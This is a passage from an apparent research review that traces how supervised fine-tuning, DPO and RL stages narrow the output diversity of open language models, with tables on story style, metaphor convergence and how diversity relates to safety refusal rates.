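Liu then repeated the cluster test on *Tülu 3*. The mean number of clusters was 9.46 in the Llama base model, 9.02 after SFT and 9.31 in the final model, which had been through both DPO and RLVR. Only SFT lowered the mean, and the later stages reversed about two-thirds of that drop. Liu still counts this pipeline as evidence that DPO drives the narrowing, because the single-cluster rate rose from 0% to 0.5%, a difference of one question.

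The paper's more cautious conclusion, that the effect depends on the training recipe, is consistent with the results from both pipelines. Tülu's developers used preference data from several domains and corrected for the judges' bias toward long answers, and either choice could have preserved diversity. RLVR could also have contributed, but the test cannot separate its effect from that of DPO.

The largest narrowing in the paper was in Qwen3-14B, where the mean number of clusters fell from 9.26 in the base model to 3.58 in the instruct model, more than four times the drop in Zephyr. Qwen's developers published no SFT checkpoint for the model, so Liu could not determine which training stage caused the narrowing and could only suppose that DPO was responsible there too.

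### Four OLMo checkpoints continuing human stories

Li and colleagues used much more text, with 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from *Tell Me a Story*, a collection written in guided workshops, and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story at four points between 40% and 90% of its length. Four checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model then generated five continuations from each point, with the same sampling settings.

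To compare styles, Li and colleagues used an embedding model trained to capture a text's style rather than its topic. They averaged the sentence embeddings in each continuation and measured how far these averages spread out. Within each continuation, they also measured how unevenly the topic shifts from sentence to sentence, since human writers mix small steps with sudden jumps. They used a classifier to estimate the share of sentences that express conflict, surprise or curiosity. The table shows the results for the *New Yorker* stories.

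| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | Final RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style variance across stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Style variance among samples from one opening (base = 1) | – | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Average distance between those samples (base = 1) | – | 1.00 | 1.14 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Unevenness of topic shifts | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
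| Sentences with conflict, surprise or curiosity (%) | 41.0 | 79.2 | 36.6 | 22.0 | 20.7 |

The first two rows seem to contradict each other. SFT accounted for 94% of the fall in diversity from the base model to the final one when measured across stories, but only 30% when measured among samples from one opening.

The reason is that the first measure combines two sources of variation. A model can write differently for different openings, and it can write differently each time it continues the same opening. The total variance is the sum of the two parts. Because the SFT model's total was 0.84 in human units, the part that came from repeated samples was at most 0.84. The second row puts that part at 0.83 times the base model's, so the base model's own part was at most about 1.0 of its total of 6.03. At least five-sixths of the base model's spread must then have come from differences between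 openings. (This assumes that both measures average over the same continuations.)

SFT therefore mostly removed differences in how the model wrote from one story to another, while DPO mostly removed differences between repeated attempts at the same story. The diversity proposition defines output diversity as variation between repeated attempts, so the second row is more relevant, and it suggests that DPO reduced diversity more than SFT did.

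It is also debatable whether the fall in variance from 6.03 to 0.84 after SFT is a loss. The base model's output varied six times as much as the human-written *New Yorker* stories, and Li and colleagues describe the model as writing in too many directions at once. SFT brought the variance close to the human level, and DPO then cut it to about half that level. A developer who wants human-like variety would worry more about the smaller drop from DPO.

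### How much of the SFT effect is the prompt?

Li and colleagues warn that their comparison between the base model and the SFT model changes the prompt as well as the training. The base model received only the opening of the story, while the tuned models received it in a chat format, with an instruction to continue in the same style to a given length.

Li and colleagues gave the base model a similar instruction in plain text to estimate how much this mattered. The table shows style variance across stories, again relative to human writing. They recalculated every figure on matched stories for this test, so the base model's *New Yorker* value is 3.02 here instead of 6.03.

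| Stories | Base, opening only | Base, with instruction | SFT | DPO | Final RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* | 3.02 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| *Tell Me a Story* | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| StoryStar | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.45 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

On the *New Yorker* stories, the instruction alone accounts for 93% of the apparent effect of SFT. Compared with the base model given the instruction, SFT lowered the variance by 0.18, and DPO lowered it by another 0.18. On the *Tell Me a Story* collection, SFT had a larger effect than DPO. On the StoryStar collection, SFT raised the variance to 1.45, and DPO then cut it to 0.31. StoryStar supplied only 100 stories, but that drop is much too large for the small sample to explain.

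Length could also have distorted the base model's figure. Its *New Yorker* continuations averaged 12 sentences, compared with 32 to 43 for the tuned models, and an average over fewer sentences is less stable. When Li and colleagues standardized every continuation to eight sentences, the base model's variance fell from 6.03 to 2.50. The tuned models' values also fell by roughly half, so the SFT share hardly changed. Length explains some of the base model's extreme value but not the pattern across stages, whereas the prompt explains much of both.

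The OLMo base model may also be unusual. Li and colleagues measured the base versions of Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B on *New Yorker* stories and found style variances between 0.39 and 0.47, less than half the human level, so there was no sixfold excess for SFT to remove. The instruct versions had lower variance than the base versions in only five of nine combinations of model and story collection, and Llama's instruct version had higher variance in all three collections. Without intermediate checkpoints, we can't tell which training stage caused these changes, but they are a reason not to generalise from OLMo's first row.

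### Flatness within a story

The two measures within a continuation are less sensitive to the prompt. With the instruction, SFT lowered both about twice as much as DPO did. The unevenness of topic shifts on *New Yorker* stories fell from 0.100 in the base model to 0.086 after SFT and 0.079 after DPO. The share of sentences with conflict, surprise or curiosity fell from 68.9% to 36.5% and then to 22.0%.

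The different types of emotional sentence declined at different stages of training. Without the instruction, sentences expressing conflict fell from 46.7% to 10.6% at SFT and changed little afterwards. Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity fell only from 32.5% to 26.0% at SFT, then to 13.6% at DPO. Li and colleagues' classifier put only 66% of test sentences in the right category, so the exact levels are uncertain, but such errors would tend to shrink the measured differences between models rather than create them.

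These results help explain why readers find tuned models' fiction flat. They do not directly show whether preference tuning narrows what models say, because a model could write five calm, evenly paced stories with five different plots.

### Repeated attempts at the same story

Style variance among samples from the same opening fell from 0.83 after SFT to 0.37 after DPO, which is the strongest evidence here that preference tuning narrows what models say. The two models were given the same prompts and sampling settings, and their continuations were of similar length. The problems with the base model do not affect this comparison.

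The earlier drop at SFT, from 1.00 to 0.83, is less certain. The base model's short continuations add noise to its style averages, which makes it look more varied than it is. Without that noise, the drop might be smaller or disappear. The average distance between samples rose by 14% at SFT. Variance can fall while average distance rises because variance squares the distances, which gives more weight to an occasional bizarre continuation. If the base model usually wrote similar continuations and occasionally a bizarre one, SFT could have removed the bizarre ones and made the rest more varied. Li and colleagues also did not repeat this measurement with the instruction added to the base model's prompt. Adding it could have raised or lowered the base model's variety.

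These results all concern style. Five continuations in the same voice might tell five different stories, and their style embeddings would barely differ. For content, Li and colleagues cite Hamilton and Mimno (2026), who studied the names, settings and professions that recur in stories by language models and traced the repetition to preference data rather than pretraining text. If they are right, at least some of the sameness comes from the preference pairs and not from the DPO loss itself.

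## Evidence that narrowing begins before preference tuning

Li and colleagues found that repeated continuations of a story lost most of their stylistic variety during DPO. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety of meaning in repeated answers from a smaller model in the same family and found that most of the loss came earlier, during SFT.

### Thirteen checkpoints from one base model

All 13 checkpoints belong to the 7-billion-parameter *Olmo 3* family: the base model, three checkpoints each from the Think and Instruct routes, and six RL-Zero models. Each wrote 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, fiction and questions about contested values. The researchers counted word sequences, computed embedding distances and Vendi Scores, and used a classifier to judge whether pairs of answers contradicted each other. For the Think models, they removed the written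 reasoning and compared only the final answers.

The table shows how the average embedding distance changed at each stage, in points, with the base model's distance on each task set to 100.

| Task | Think: SFT | DPO | RL | Left | Instruct: SFT | DPO | RL | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Fiction (WritingPrompts) | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37 | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37 |
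| Contested values (PRISM) | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22 | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | −56 | −7 | +9 | 46 | −47 | −15 | −2 | 35 |
| News summaries (XSum) | −80 | −6 | +6 | 20 | −37 | −44 | 0 | 18 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −66 | −13 | 0 | 21 | −8 | −48 | −12 | 33 |
| Algebra (MATH) | −63 | +5 | +1 | 43 | −10 | −42 | −9 | 39 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | −64 | −6 | 0 | 30 | −39 | +21 | −37 | 45 |

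In the Think route, SFT accounts for the entire net loss of diversity, because RL restored the small amount that DPO removed. In the Instruct route, SFT accounts for 38 of the 66 points lost (58%). So on average, the diversity proposition fails in both routes.

On the Instruct route, SFT removed more diversity than DPO on nine of the 15 tasks, including fiction, contested values, general instructions and a set of real user requests, where variety matters most to a reader. Karouzos and colleagues describe the loss as sharpest at DPO, but that is true of only the other six tasks. By the Vendi Score, 16 stories from the base model were equivalent to 6.9 completely different ones. The number fell to 3.2 after Instruct SFT, 2.8 after DPO and 2.6 after RL.

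The amount of narrowing still depends on the measure. On contested values, the Think model's answers moved much closer together in embedding space but contradicted each other almost as much as the base model's did. The contradiction score, where 1 is neutral and higher values mean more contradiction, fell from 1.09 in the base model to 1.04 in the Think model and 0.95 in the Instruct model. The researchers could not tell whether the remaining contradictions reflected different points of view or incoherence.

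The RL-Zero models, which skipped SFT and DPO, kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. This shows that post-training doesn't have to narrow a model much. But a model that still behaves much like its base model will keep most of its diversity, and the RL-Zero models had improved much less than the finished Think and Instruct models. A judge model chose RL-Zero stories over the base model's only about half the time, compared with 97% for Think and Instruct. On GSM8K, the RL-Zero models solved 50–61% of the problems on the first try, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

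### An SFT stage that restored variety

The two routes used different SFT data. The Think model was trained on about 2.3 million answers with reasoning traces, all from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct model was trained on about 2.2 million examples without reasoning traces, drawn from several sources, including three versions of GPT. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep loss of diversity in the Think route to the similarity of its teachers' answers, as one would expect if SFT copies the spread of its data.

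The Instruct figures are harder to interpret because Instruct SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint. Over the full training sequence, average diversity fell from 100 in the base model to 38 after the first round of SFT, rose to 62 after the second, then fell to 39 after DPO and finally to 34. The 38-point loss listed for Instruct SFT in the table is therefore the net result of a 62-point loss in the first round and a 24-point gain in the second. DPO then removed 23 points, nearly as much as the second round had restored.

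The recovery varied by task. On TruthfulQA, diversity rose from 34% to 92% of the base level. In fiction it rose only from 44% to 51%, and on the real user requests it fell from 48% to 39%. DPO mostly reduced diversity where much of it remained after the second round of SFT.

Both rounds of SFT used the same loss, so the rise is good evidence that SFT's effect on diversity depends on the data and the starting model. It doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers, because the second dataset also covered different tasks and its answers had no reasoning before them. A direct test would train the same base model twice on the same prompts, once with answers from two teachers and once with answers from ten. The researchers leave experiments of this kind to future work.

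### Why DPO had little left to remove

DPO can't remove much variety from a model that has little. Suppose that after SFT one model gives the four monsters probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, while another gives the ghost 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. The first model has 3.6 effective answers and the second has 1.2. Since the minimum is one, DPO could remove at most 2.6 from the first and 0.2 from the second, however strongly the judges favoured the ghost.

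Karouzos and colleagues also argue that when a model has already collapsed, the chosen and rejected answers are both close to its most likely answer, so the gradient update is small. For example, a pair that contrasts two descriptions of the same ghost teaches the model about wording but hardly changes how often it writes about a worm. This explanation assumes that the preference pairs resemble the model's own answers, which the researchers did not measure.

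DPO removed about 11% of the diversity that the Think model still had, but 37% of what the Instruct model had. The Think model having less diversity left to lose doesn't fully explain this gap. The preference data could explain some of it, because the Instruct set was larger and included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT.

Both routes ended at a similar level of diversity, and the researchers conclude that data composition determines when a model reaches its diversity floor but not how low the floor is. Two routes are weak evidence for a general floor, especially when they share a base model, a first round of SFT and an RL method.

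### Does written reasoning cause the loss?

The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and this format could itself have made their answers more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section so that the models went straight to the answer. They report that this did not restore diversity, and conclude that the narrowing lies in the model's weights, not the format.

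Their measurements support this on most tasks but not on summaries. When the finished Think model answered without reasoning, the average distance between its summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On the two news collections, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220 and from 0.092 to 0.167. The summaries also got worse. On one news collection, a judge preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries 98% of the time with reasoning and 50% without it. Some of the recovered variety may therefore have come from bad summaries.

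### Removed errors and lost alternatives

A model that stops making mistakes will give less varied answers even if it keeps every good one. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate this effect from the loss of good answers on six tasks whose answers a program can check. They calculated the average distance among all 16 answers, then among only the correct ones. If both distances fall by the same amount, the model has lost good alternatives, but if the distance among correct answers hardly falls, most of the lost variety was errors.

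On IFEval, a set of instructions with checkable constraints, the distance among all answers fell from 0.349 in the base model to 0.196 in the finished Think model. Among correct answers, it fell almost as much, from 0.333 to 0.187, so nearly all of the loss was real narrowing rather than the removal of wrong answers. The researchers report a share of 83.4%, but their listed distances imply about 95% for Think and 91% for Instruct.

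The discrepancy is more serious for MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The researchers say that narrowing accounted for 38% of the loss, but their distances imply 62–65% in the two finished models. The same distances give a share close to 38% for removed errors, so the two shares may have been swapped. On HumanEval, another coding set, narrowing explains at most about 10% of the loss. The tasks differ whichever MBPP figure is correct, but the text alone doesn't establish whether most of the variety lost on MBPP was worth having.

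The same data show when the narrowing among correct answers happened. The next table gives the average distance between these answers after each stage, leaving out HumanEval because the base model solved too few of its problems for a useful comparison.

| Task | Base | Think: SFT | DPO | Final | Instruct: SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.333 | 0.180 | 0.159 | 0.187 | 0.171 | 0.155 | 0.155 |
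| MBPP | 0.196 | 0.058 | 0.067 | 0.064 | 0.098 | 0.059 | 0.058 |
| Algebra | 0.119 | 0.051 | 0.053 | 0.059 | 0.110 | 0.067 | 0.057 |
| Geometry | 0.145 | 0.080 | 0.082 | 0.091 | 0.140 | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| GSM8K | 0.135 | 0.060 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.098 | 0.137 | 0.074 |

In the Think route, SFT accounted for nearly all of the narrowing on every task. In the Instruct route, most of the narrowing happened during SFT for IFEval and MBPP, during DPO for algebra and geometry, and during RL for GSM8K. The overall pattern, including the differences between tasks, therefore remains when the errors are removed.

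The filter also introduces a bias, because the base model's average covers only problems that it solved at least twice in 16 attempts. If harder problems allow more varied solutions, the comparison understates how much later training narrowed the model.

No such filter exists for fiction, where it would be most useful. The base model's stories scored 0.23 on the measure of distinct word sequences, compared with 0.80 for the finished Think model. The base model's stories differed widely in meaning, so the low score probably means that many of them repeated the same phrases over and over. Some of the 49 to 56 points lost at SFT may therefore come from the removal of broken text. The drop from SFT to DPO, which doesn't have this problem, was fairly small. The distance between stories fell by 15% in the Think route and 18% in the Instruct route.

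### Narrowing within a single answer

The range of plausible continuations can also narrow as a model generates text. *Beyond Surface Alignment* measures this with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens.

In both the base and instruct versions of Llama-3-70B, the branching factor shrinks as the output gets longer. One experiment replaced the text a model had written so far with random tokens. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued writing, in both base and tuned models. Some narrowing therefore comes from a model conditioning on its own earlier output, even before any post-training. Tuning also strongly concentrates probability on fewer tokens near the start of the answer.

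That early concentration matters more for output diversity than the later decline, because a single early choice can determine what the whole answer is about. The results are also better evidence about tuning as a whole than about its individual stages. For OLMo-2, the base model is compared with the DPO version, so the difference combines the effects of SFT and DPO.

### Answers that are already alike after SFT

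Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, looked for convergence in four models from the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 families. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured the average cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings. The last column of the table gives the change at DPO as a fall in distance (1 minus the similarity).

| Model | Similarity after SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | Fall in distance at DPO |
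|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 | 15% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 | 13% |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 | 33% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 | 32% |

Answers were already similar after SFT, and the prompts with the most uniform answers at that stage were largely the same ones that had the most uniform answers after DPO and RLVR. The published samples include one metaphor about time from each of the 12 checkpoints, and all 12 compare time to a river.

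Fortier and colleagues call the later increases modest, which is fair for Olmo 3, but in both Tülu models DPO removed about a third of the remaining distance between answers. Fortier and colleagues also chose prompts that other researchers already knew to produce similar answers, and any two answers to the same question will share some meaning. A similarity of 0.7 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar 50 human answers would be.

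The comparison excludes base models because they need special prompts to answer. It therefore can't show that SFT reduced diversity more than DPO did. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model, SFT would account for more of the loss only if the similarity of the base model's responses to these prompts was below about 0.61.

### What a single metaphor can teach

Similarity after SFT could come from the SFT data or from tendencies already in the base model. To tell these apart, Fortier and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors. None of the 30 concerned the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images they expected the model to use most. They then sampled 100 metaphors on each topic. The model still usually described time as a river, nostalgia as a photograph, doubt as a shadow and language as a map, while its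 metaphors for hope were more varied.

Next, they added one metaphor per topic to the training data and trained again. When the added metaphor used the model's most common image, that image appeared in 48–92% of the new samples. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1–12%. They also tried implausible food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich, and the model learned none of them. The model learned the sandwich metaphor only after 5 to 7 copies, whereas one copy was enough to strengthen the river metaphor.

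Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can reveal and amplify convergence but can't introduce it. The result with repeated copies is a counterexample, because 5 to 7 examples are well under 1% of the training set. But the model trained on each example 14 times, and each example exactly matched the test prompt. Real SFT data would rarely contain several copies of the same odd metaphor. It often contains one teacher's habits spread across thousands of similar prompts, which the experiment did not test.

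The failure of a single food metaphor is also weaker evidence than it looks. SFT has the strongest effect on improbable words, so "sandwich" may have become much more probable but still too rare to appear in 100 samples. The main tests also used a sampling setting that discards the least likely tokens, up to a tenth of the total probability, so the model could have learned an image that never appeared in the samples.

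In a repeat of the experiment that trained all the weights, the food metaphors unexpectedly made the dominant image less common on all five topics, although the model never used the food images. The river image fell from 57% to 39% and the photograph from 79% to 32%. The changes on doubt and hope were only four points, which could be chance, but the larger drops suggest that unusual examples can weaken a model's default choices even when the model doesn't copy them. This supports the case for more varied data and fits poorly with the researchers' view that diversifying instruction data might not be a direct remedy.

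### Is pretraining the source?

If pretraining creates the preference for certain images, base models should show it too. When Fortier and colleagues gave three base models a plain request to complete a metaphor, the images were fairly varied. They then put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same request. With this addition, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of samples, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. The most common image was less dominant for other topics, appearing in 16% to 56% of samples.

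This is convincing evidence that a base model can produce uniform answers without any SFT, but less convincing evidence that pretraining determines how uniform a chat model will be. When the prompt included three well-worn metaphors as examples, 82% of the Llama model's continuations used a river. With three less conventional examples, 27% did, and most of the rest were spread over 26 other images. The same model had therefore learned both repetitive and varied ways of writing. SFT may work like a permanent prompt that selects the more conventional one.

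The most common image can also change after tuning. The Olmo 3 base model most often used a thief, but the published samples from its tuned versions all use a river. The prompts were not identical, so SFT may not be the only reason. Fortier and colleagues found that Llama's most common image sometimes changed between the base model, their own SFT model and Meta's instruct model.

Another doubt is that the opening phrase could have prompted the base model to imitate the habits of earlier tuned models. The phrase sounds like a chatbot, and the pretraining text may include chatbot conversations. The researchers suggest that Qwen3 needed less guidance to converge because it had seen more text of this kind. They did not analyse the pretraining data in depth, and in a preliminary check, an image's frequency in that data was not enough to predict convergence.

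The evidence fits the view that pretraining supplies a set of likely answers and SFT strongly influences how often the model gives the most likely one. In the run that trained all the weights, adding a single example raised the river's share of samples from 57% to 90%. In *Olmo 3*, two checkpoints with the same pretraining but different SFT kept 38% and 62% of the base model's diversity.

### When SFT makes a model more varied

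The second round of SFT in *Olmo 3* was not a freak result. Skobelev and colleagues, whose fine-tuning experiments moved models towards the diversity of human answers from both directions, also derive a formula that explains how this can happen. For a data distribution p with collision probability C(p), suppose that several training runs produce models whose average distribution is p + b, where b is the bias. The models' expected collision probability is then

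C(p) + variance between runs + ‖b‖² + 2 p·b

The second and third terms are never negative, so they can only increase repetition. The last term is positive when the models put too much probability on answers that are common in the data, and negative when they put too much on rare ones.

For the four monsters, C(p) is 0.30. If the average model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the bias terms add 0.015 and 0.05. The collision probability is then 0.365 before any variance between runs, so the models are more repetitive than the data. If the average model instead gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, the terms are 0.02 and −0.06. The collision probability is then 0.26, and the models are more varied than the data.

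Skobelev and colleagues tested this by training 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages with known probabilities. Models that started from random weights were too varied when trained on the least data, because they had not yet learned which tokens were common. With more data, most became slightly too repetitive. Both errors shrank as the models came closer to the true distribution.

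Fine-tuning on small datasets could also make real models less diverse. Of the four models in the survey experiments, Qwen3.5-2B started closest to the human answers in diversity. Early fine-tuning on the US General Social Survey raised its median collision probability to 2.22 times the human level, before more data brought it back down. Beyond about 3,000 examples, the median was within 10% of the human level for all four models on all three surveys.

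These results are compatible with the metaphor experiments. One unusual example may do little to change a model's strong tendency, while thousands of real human answers can change how often it gives each response. The survey task was easier in one respect, because the model only had to choose from a list of options, not generate a new one. The programming experiment required complete programs and gave a similar result, although it compared the structure of the code, not the ideas behind it.

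The developers had already post-trained all four models, so the experiments do not measure how the first round of SFT affects a base model. They do show that SFT with some datasets does not narrow a model's outputs.

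## Why the two effects are hard to separate

No published study seems to have measured safety and diversity together at every stage of one training pipeline. The closest evidence comes from two separate studies of the released checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter *Olmo 3* models, one of which tested safety and the other diversity.

### The same checkpoints in two studies

The safety figures below are the unsafe response rates from *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. The diversity figures are from Karouzos and colleagues and show the average embedding distance between repeated answers over 15 tasks, scaled so that the base model is 100.

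| Checkpoint | Unsafe on SORRY-Bench (%) | Unsafe on AILuminate (%) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 | 100 |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 | 38 |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2 | 18.2 | 34 |
| Think, after RL | 7.6 | 15.3 | 38 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 | 62 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3 | 8.9 | 39 |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9 | 9.8 | 34 |

SFT accounts for 38 of the 66 points of diversity lost in the Instruct route (58%), DPO for 23 (35%) and the final RL stage for 5 (8%). In the Think route, SFT accounts for the whole net loss. SFT also improved safety the most in both routes. DPO reduced diversity in both routes without lowering the unsafe response rate in either. Taken at face value, these figures support the safety proposition and contradict the diversity proposition.

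The second round of SFT, which turned the Think model's SFT checkpoint into the Instruct model's, improved both safety and diversity. DPO then made both worse. A single training step can make a model safer and its outputs more diverse, although some of the safety gain here may have come from dropping the written reasoning.

The safety study used harmful prompts and the diversity study used ordinary tasks, so no prompt has both a safety score and a diversity score. The studies also sampled answers differently. The safety study took one answer per prompt from each model, always choosing the most likely token, while the diversity study took 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6.

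The difference in sampling probably matters little for safety. The safety researchers also tested the Instruct SFT checkpoint at different temperatures. Its unsafe response rate stayed between 3.0% and 4.1% on SORRY-Bench and between 5.2% and 6.4% on AILuminate at temperatures up to 1.0, and rose clearly only at 1.3.

These tests also show how much the results vary between runs. A second run of the SFT checkpoint at the original settings gave 3.9% instead of 3.0% on SORRY-Bench and 5.4% instead of 4.8% on AILuminate, and only 63% and 55% of the answers were identical. The finished Instruct model's 3.9% on SORRY-Bench is therefore no different from the rerun. The 4.1-point rise on AILuminate after DPO is probably real, because it is about seven times the gap between the two runs.

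### Data, length and order

How much each stage contributes to the change depends on its data, its length and its place in the sequence, as well as on its loss function. SFT's larger share of the drop in diversity therefore does not mean that its loss function narrows a model more strongly. The Instruct model trained on about 4.5 million SFT examples over two rounds, which lowered diversity by a net 38 points, while its DPO stage used about 260,000 preference pairs and lowered diversity by 23 points. Comparing the drop per example would prove little, because the effects need not grow in proportion to the data.

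SFT also has the advantage of coming first in both routes. None of the released *Olmo 3* checkpoints went through DPO without SFT, so comparing checkpoints can't show what DPO would have done if it had come first.

### The base model gets a different prompt

Developers train chat models, but not base models, with a chat template, a fixed format that marks where the user's message ends and the assistant's answer begins. The *Olmo 3* safety study gave the base model each request as plain text to complete and used a chat template for every later checkpoint. The measured effect of SFT therefore includes the effect of the change in format.

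The prompt format can change both safety and output diversity. Karouzos and colleagues cite *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that chat templates themselves cause diversity collapse. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* cites Peng and colleagues (2024), who show that the system prompt can affect a model's measured safety.

Suppose a base model scores 100 for diversity on bare prompts and 70 when the prompt includes a plain-text instruction. The SFT model scores 60 with that instruction and 40 with its chat template. The usual comparison, from 100 to 40, shows a loss of 60 points, but the loss is only 10 when both models get the same plain-text instruction. Li and colleagues similarly found that adding an instruction to the base model's prompt accounted for most of the apparent effect of SFT on *New Yorker* stories.

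A chat template has its effect largely because SFT taught the model how to write after it, so the change from 60 to 40 is partly a result of training too. The smaller number therefore isn't necessarily the right one. Testing the model with its template shows what users will see, while testing without it shows what variety the weights still contain.

The change of prompt doesn't affect the step from SFT to DPO, because both checkpoints use the same template. In the Instruct route, the 23-point loss of diversity from DPO is therefore more reliable than the 38-point loss from SFT. If the change of prompt caused more than 15 of those 38 points, DPO removed more diversity than SFT. For the same to be true in the Think route, the prompt would have to account for more than 58 of SFT's 62 points, which is hard to believe.

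The sampling temperature may bias the result the other way. The developers recommend a temperature of 1.0 for the base model, but Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 for every checkpoint to keep the comparison fair. The base model probably writes more varied text at 1.0, so the loss of diversity during SFT could look larger at that setting.

### Refusals are nearly identical texts

A model that refuses a prompt gives almost the same answer every time, so learning to refuse lowers measured diversity even if nothing else changes. Suppose 20 of the 100 prompts in a test are harmful, and repeated answers to every prompt have an average distance of 0.30. If the model learns to refuse all 20, and repeated refusals have an average distance of 0.05, the average over the test falls by 17%, from 0.30 to 0.25. The model's answers are still as varied as before on the other 80 prompts, where variety is useful.

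Partial refusal has the opposite effect. A refusal and a working scam message are very different texts, so a model that sometimes refuses can look more varied than one that never does. Let two refusals be 0.05 apart, two scam messages 0.30 apart, and a refusal and a scam message 0.70 apart. If the model refuses with probability r, the expected distance between two of its answers is

0.05 r² + 0.30 (1 − r)² + 0.70 × 2r(1 − r)

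| Chance of refusal | Expected distance |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0.17 |
| 100% | 0.05 |

If SFT raised the refusal rate on this prompt from 0% to 50% and DPO then raised it to 100%, each stage would have increased refusals by 50 percentage points. But SFT would seem to add variety, while DPO would seem to remove nearly all of it.

Narrowing the output distribution can also change the refusal rate. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 80% of the time, and preference tuning squares the probabilities of refusing and answering before normalising them, as typicality bias can do. The refusal rate rises to 94%. With an initial refusal rate of 30%, the same sharpening would lower it to 16%. On harmful prompts, a change in safety and a change in diversity can therefore be the same shift in probabilities.

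Sharpening doesn't change which answer is most likely, so a safety test that uses only that answer will usually fail to detect sharpening. The *Olmo 3* safety study used only the most likely answer, so its results can't show whether refusals became more or less consistent across repeated samples.

A study can avoid much of the problem by measuring diversity only on prompts that every checkpoint answers, and reporting results on harmful prompts separately. Karouzos and colleagues mostly used tasks that few models would refuse, such as summaries, mathematics and fiction, so refusals probably explain little of the drop in average diversity they report.

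### Safety and diversity in the same models

Janiak and colleagues measured both safety and output diversity in one set of models. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a base model from 2023, on general instructions, then trained four versions of the result on a mixture of general preference data and safety data from PKU-SafeRLHF. Each version used a different method: DPO, PPO, ORPO or Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO). KTO learns from individual answers labelled good or bad instead of from pairs of answers.

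A larger Llama model judged the answers to three sets of harmful prompts. The PKU-SafeRLHF prompts resembled the safety training data, while the BeaverTails and DataAdvisor prompts came from other sources. To measure diversity, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in four harmless sets. The table gives the results at a temperature of 1.0. The last two columns average the published scores for semantic diversity (embedding distance) and lexical diversity (distinct word sequences) over the four harmless sets.

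| Model | Harmful answers, PKU-SafeRLHF (%) | BeaverTails (%) | DataAdvisor (%) | Semantic diversity | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5 | 58.1 | 91.3 | 0.282 | 0.770 |
| DPO | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 0.264 | 0.781 |
| PPO | 5.2 | 17.9 | 2.0 | 0.279 | 0.770 |
| ORPO | 8.5 | 41.6 | 45.8 | 0.289 | 0.800 |
| KTO | 4.0 | 28.6 | 34.3 | 0.240 | 0.784 |

The SFT model had no safety examples in its training data, so all three sets of harmful prompts were unfamiliar to it. It gave harmful answers to 91.3% of the DataAdvisor set. Its better score on PKU-SafeRLHF more likely reflects easier prompts, since the researchers kept only those to which both answers in the original dataset were safe. These results show that general SFT teaches little safety, but not whether SFT on refusals generalises.

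They also show that preference tuning can produce most of a pipeline's safety when the safety data are used at that stage. DPO cut the rate of harmful answers on DataAdvisor from 91.3% to 2.4%. The tuned model wrongly refused at most 2.2% of ordinary instructions, although that test did not focus on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

DPO succeeded for Janiak and colleagues but failed for Menezes and colleagues, although both teams started from a model without refusal training and used β = 0.1. Janiak and colleagues went through their training data five times, while Menezes and colleagues stopped after 153 steps. Janiak and colleagues' SFT model also already avoided harmful answers on most of the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, so DPO had some safe behaviour to build on. Whether DPO can teach refusal may depend more on the starting model and the amount of training than on the loss.

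Preference training also did more than select safe answers that the SFT model already produced. Janiak and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from the SFT model and kept the one that PPO's reward model scored highest. That answer was still harmful for 73.9% of the DataAdvisor prompts, compared with 2.0% after PPO training with the same reward model.

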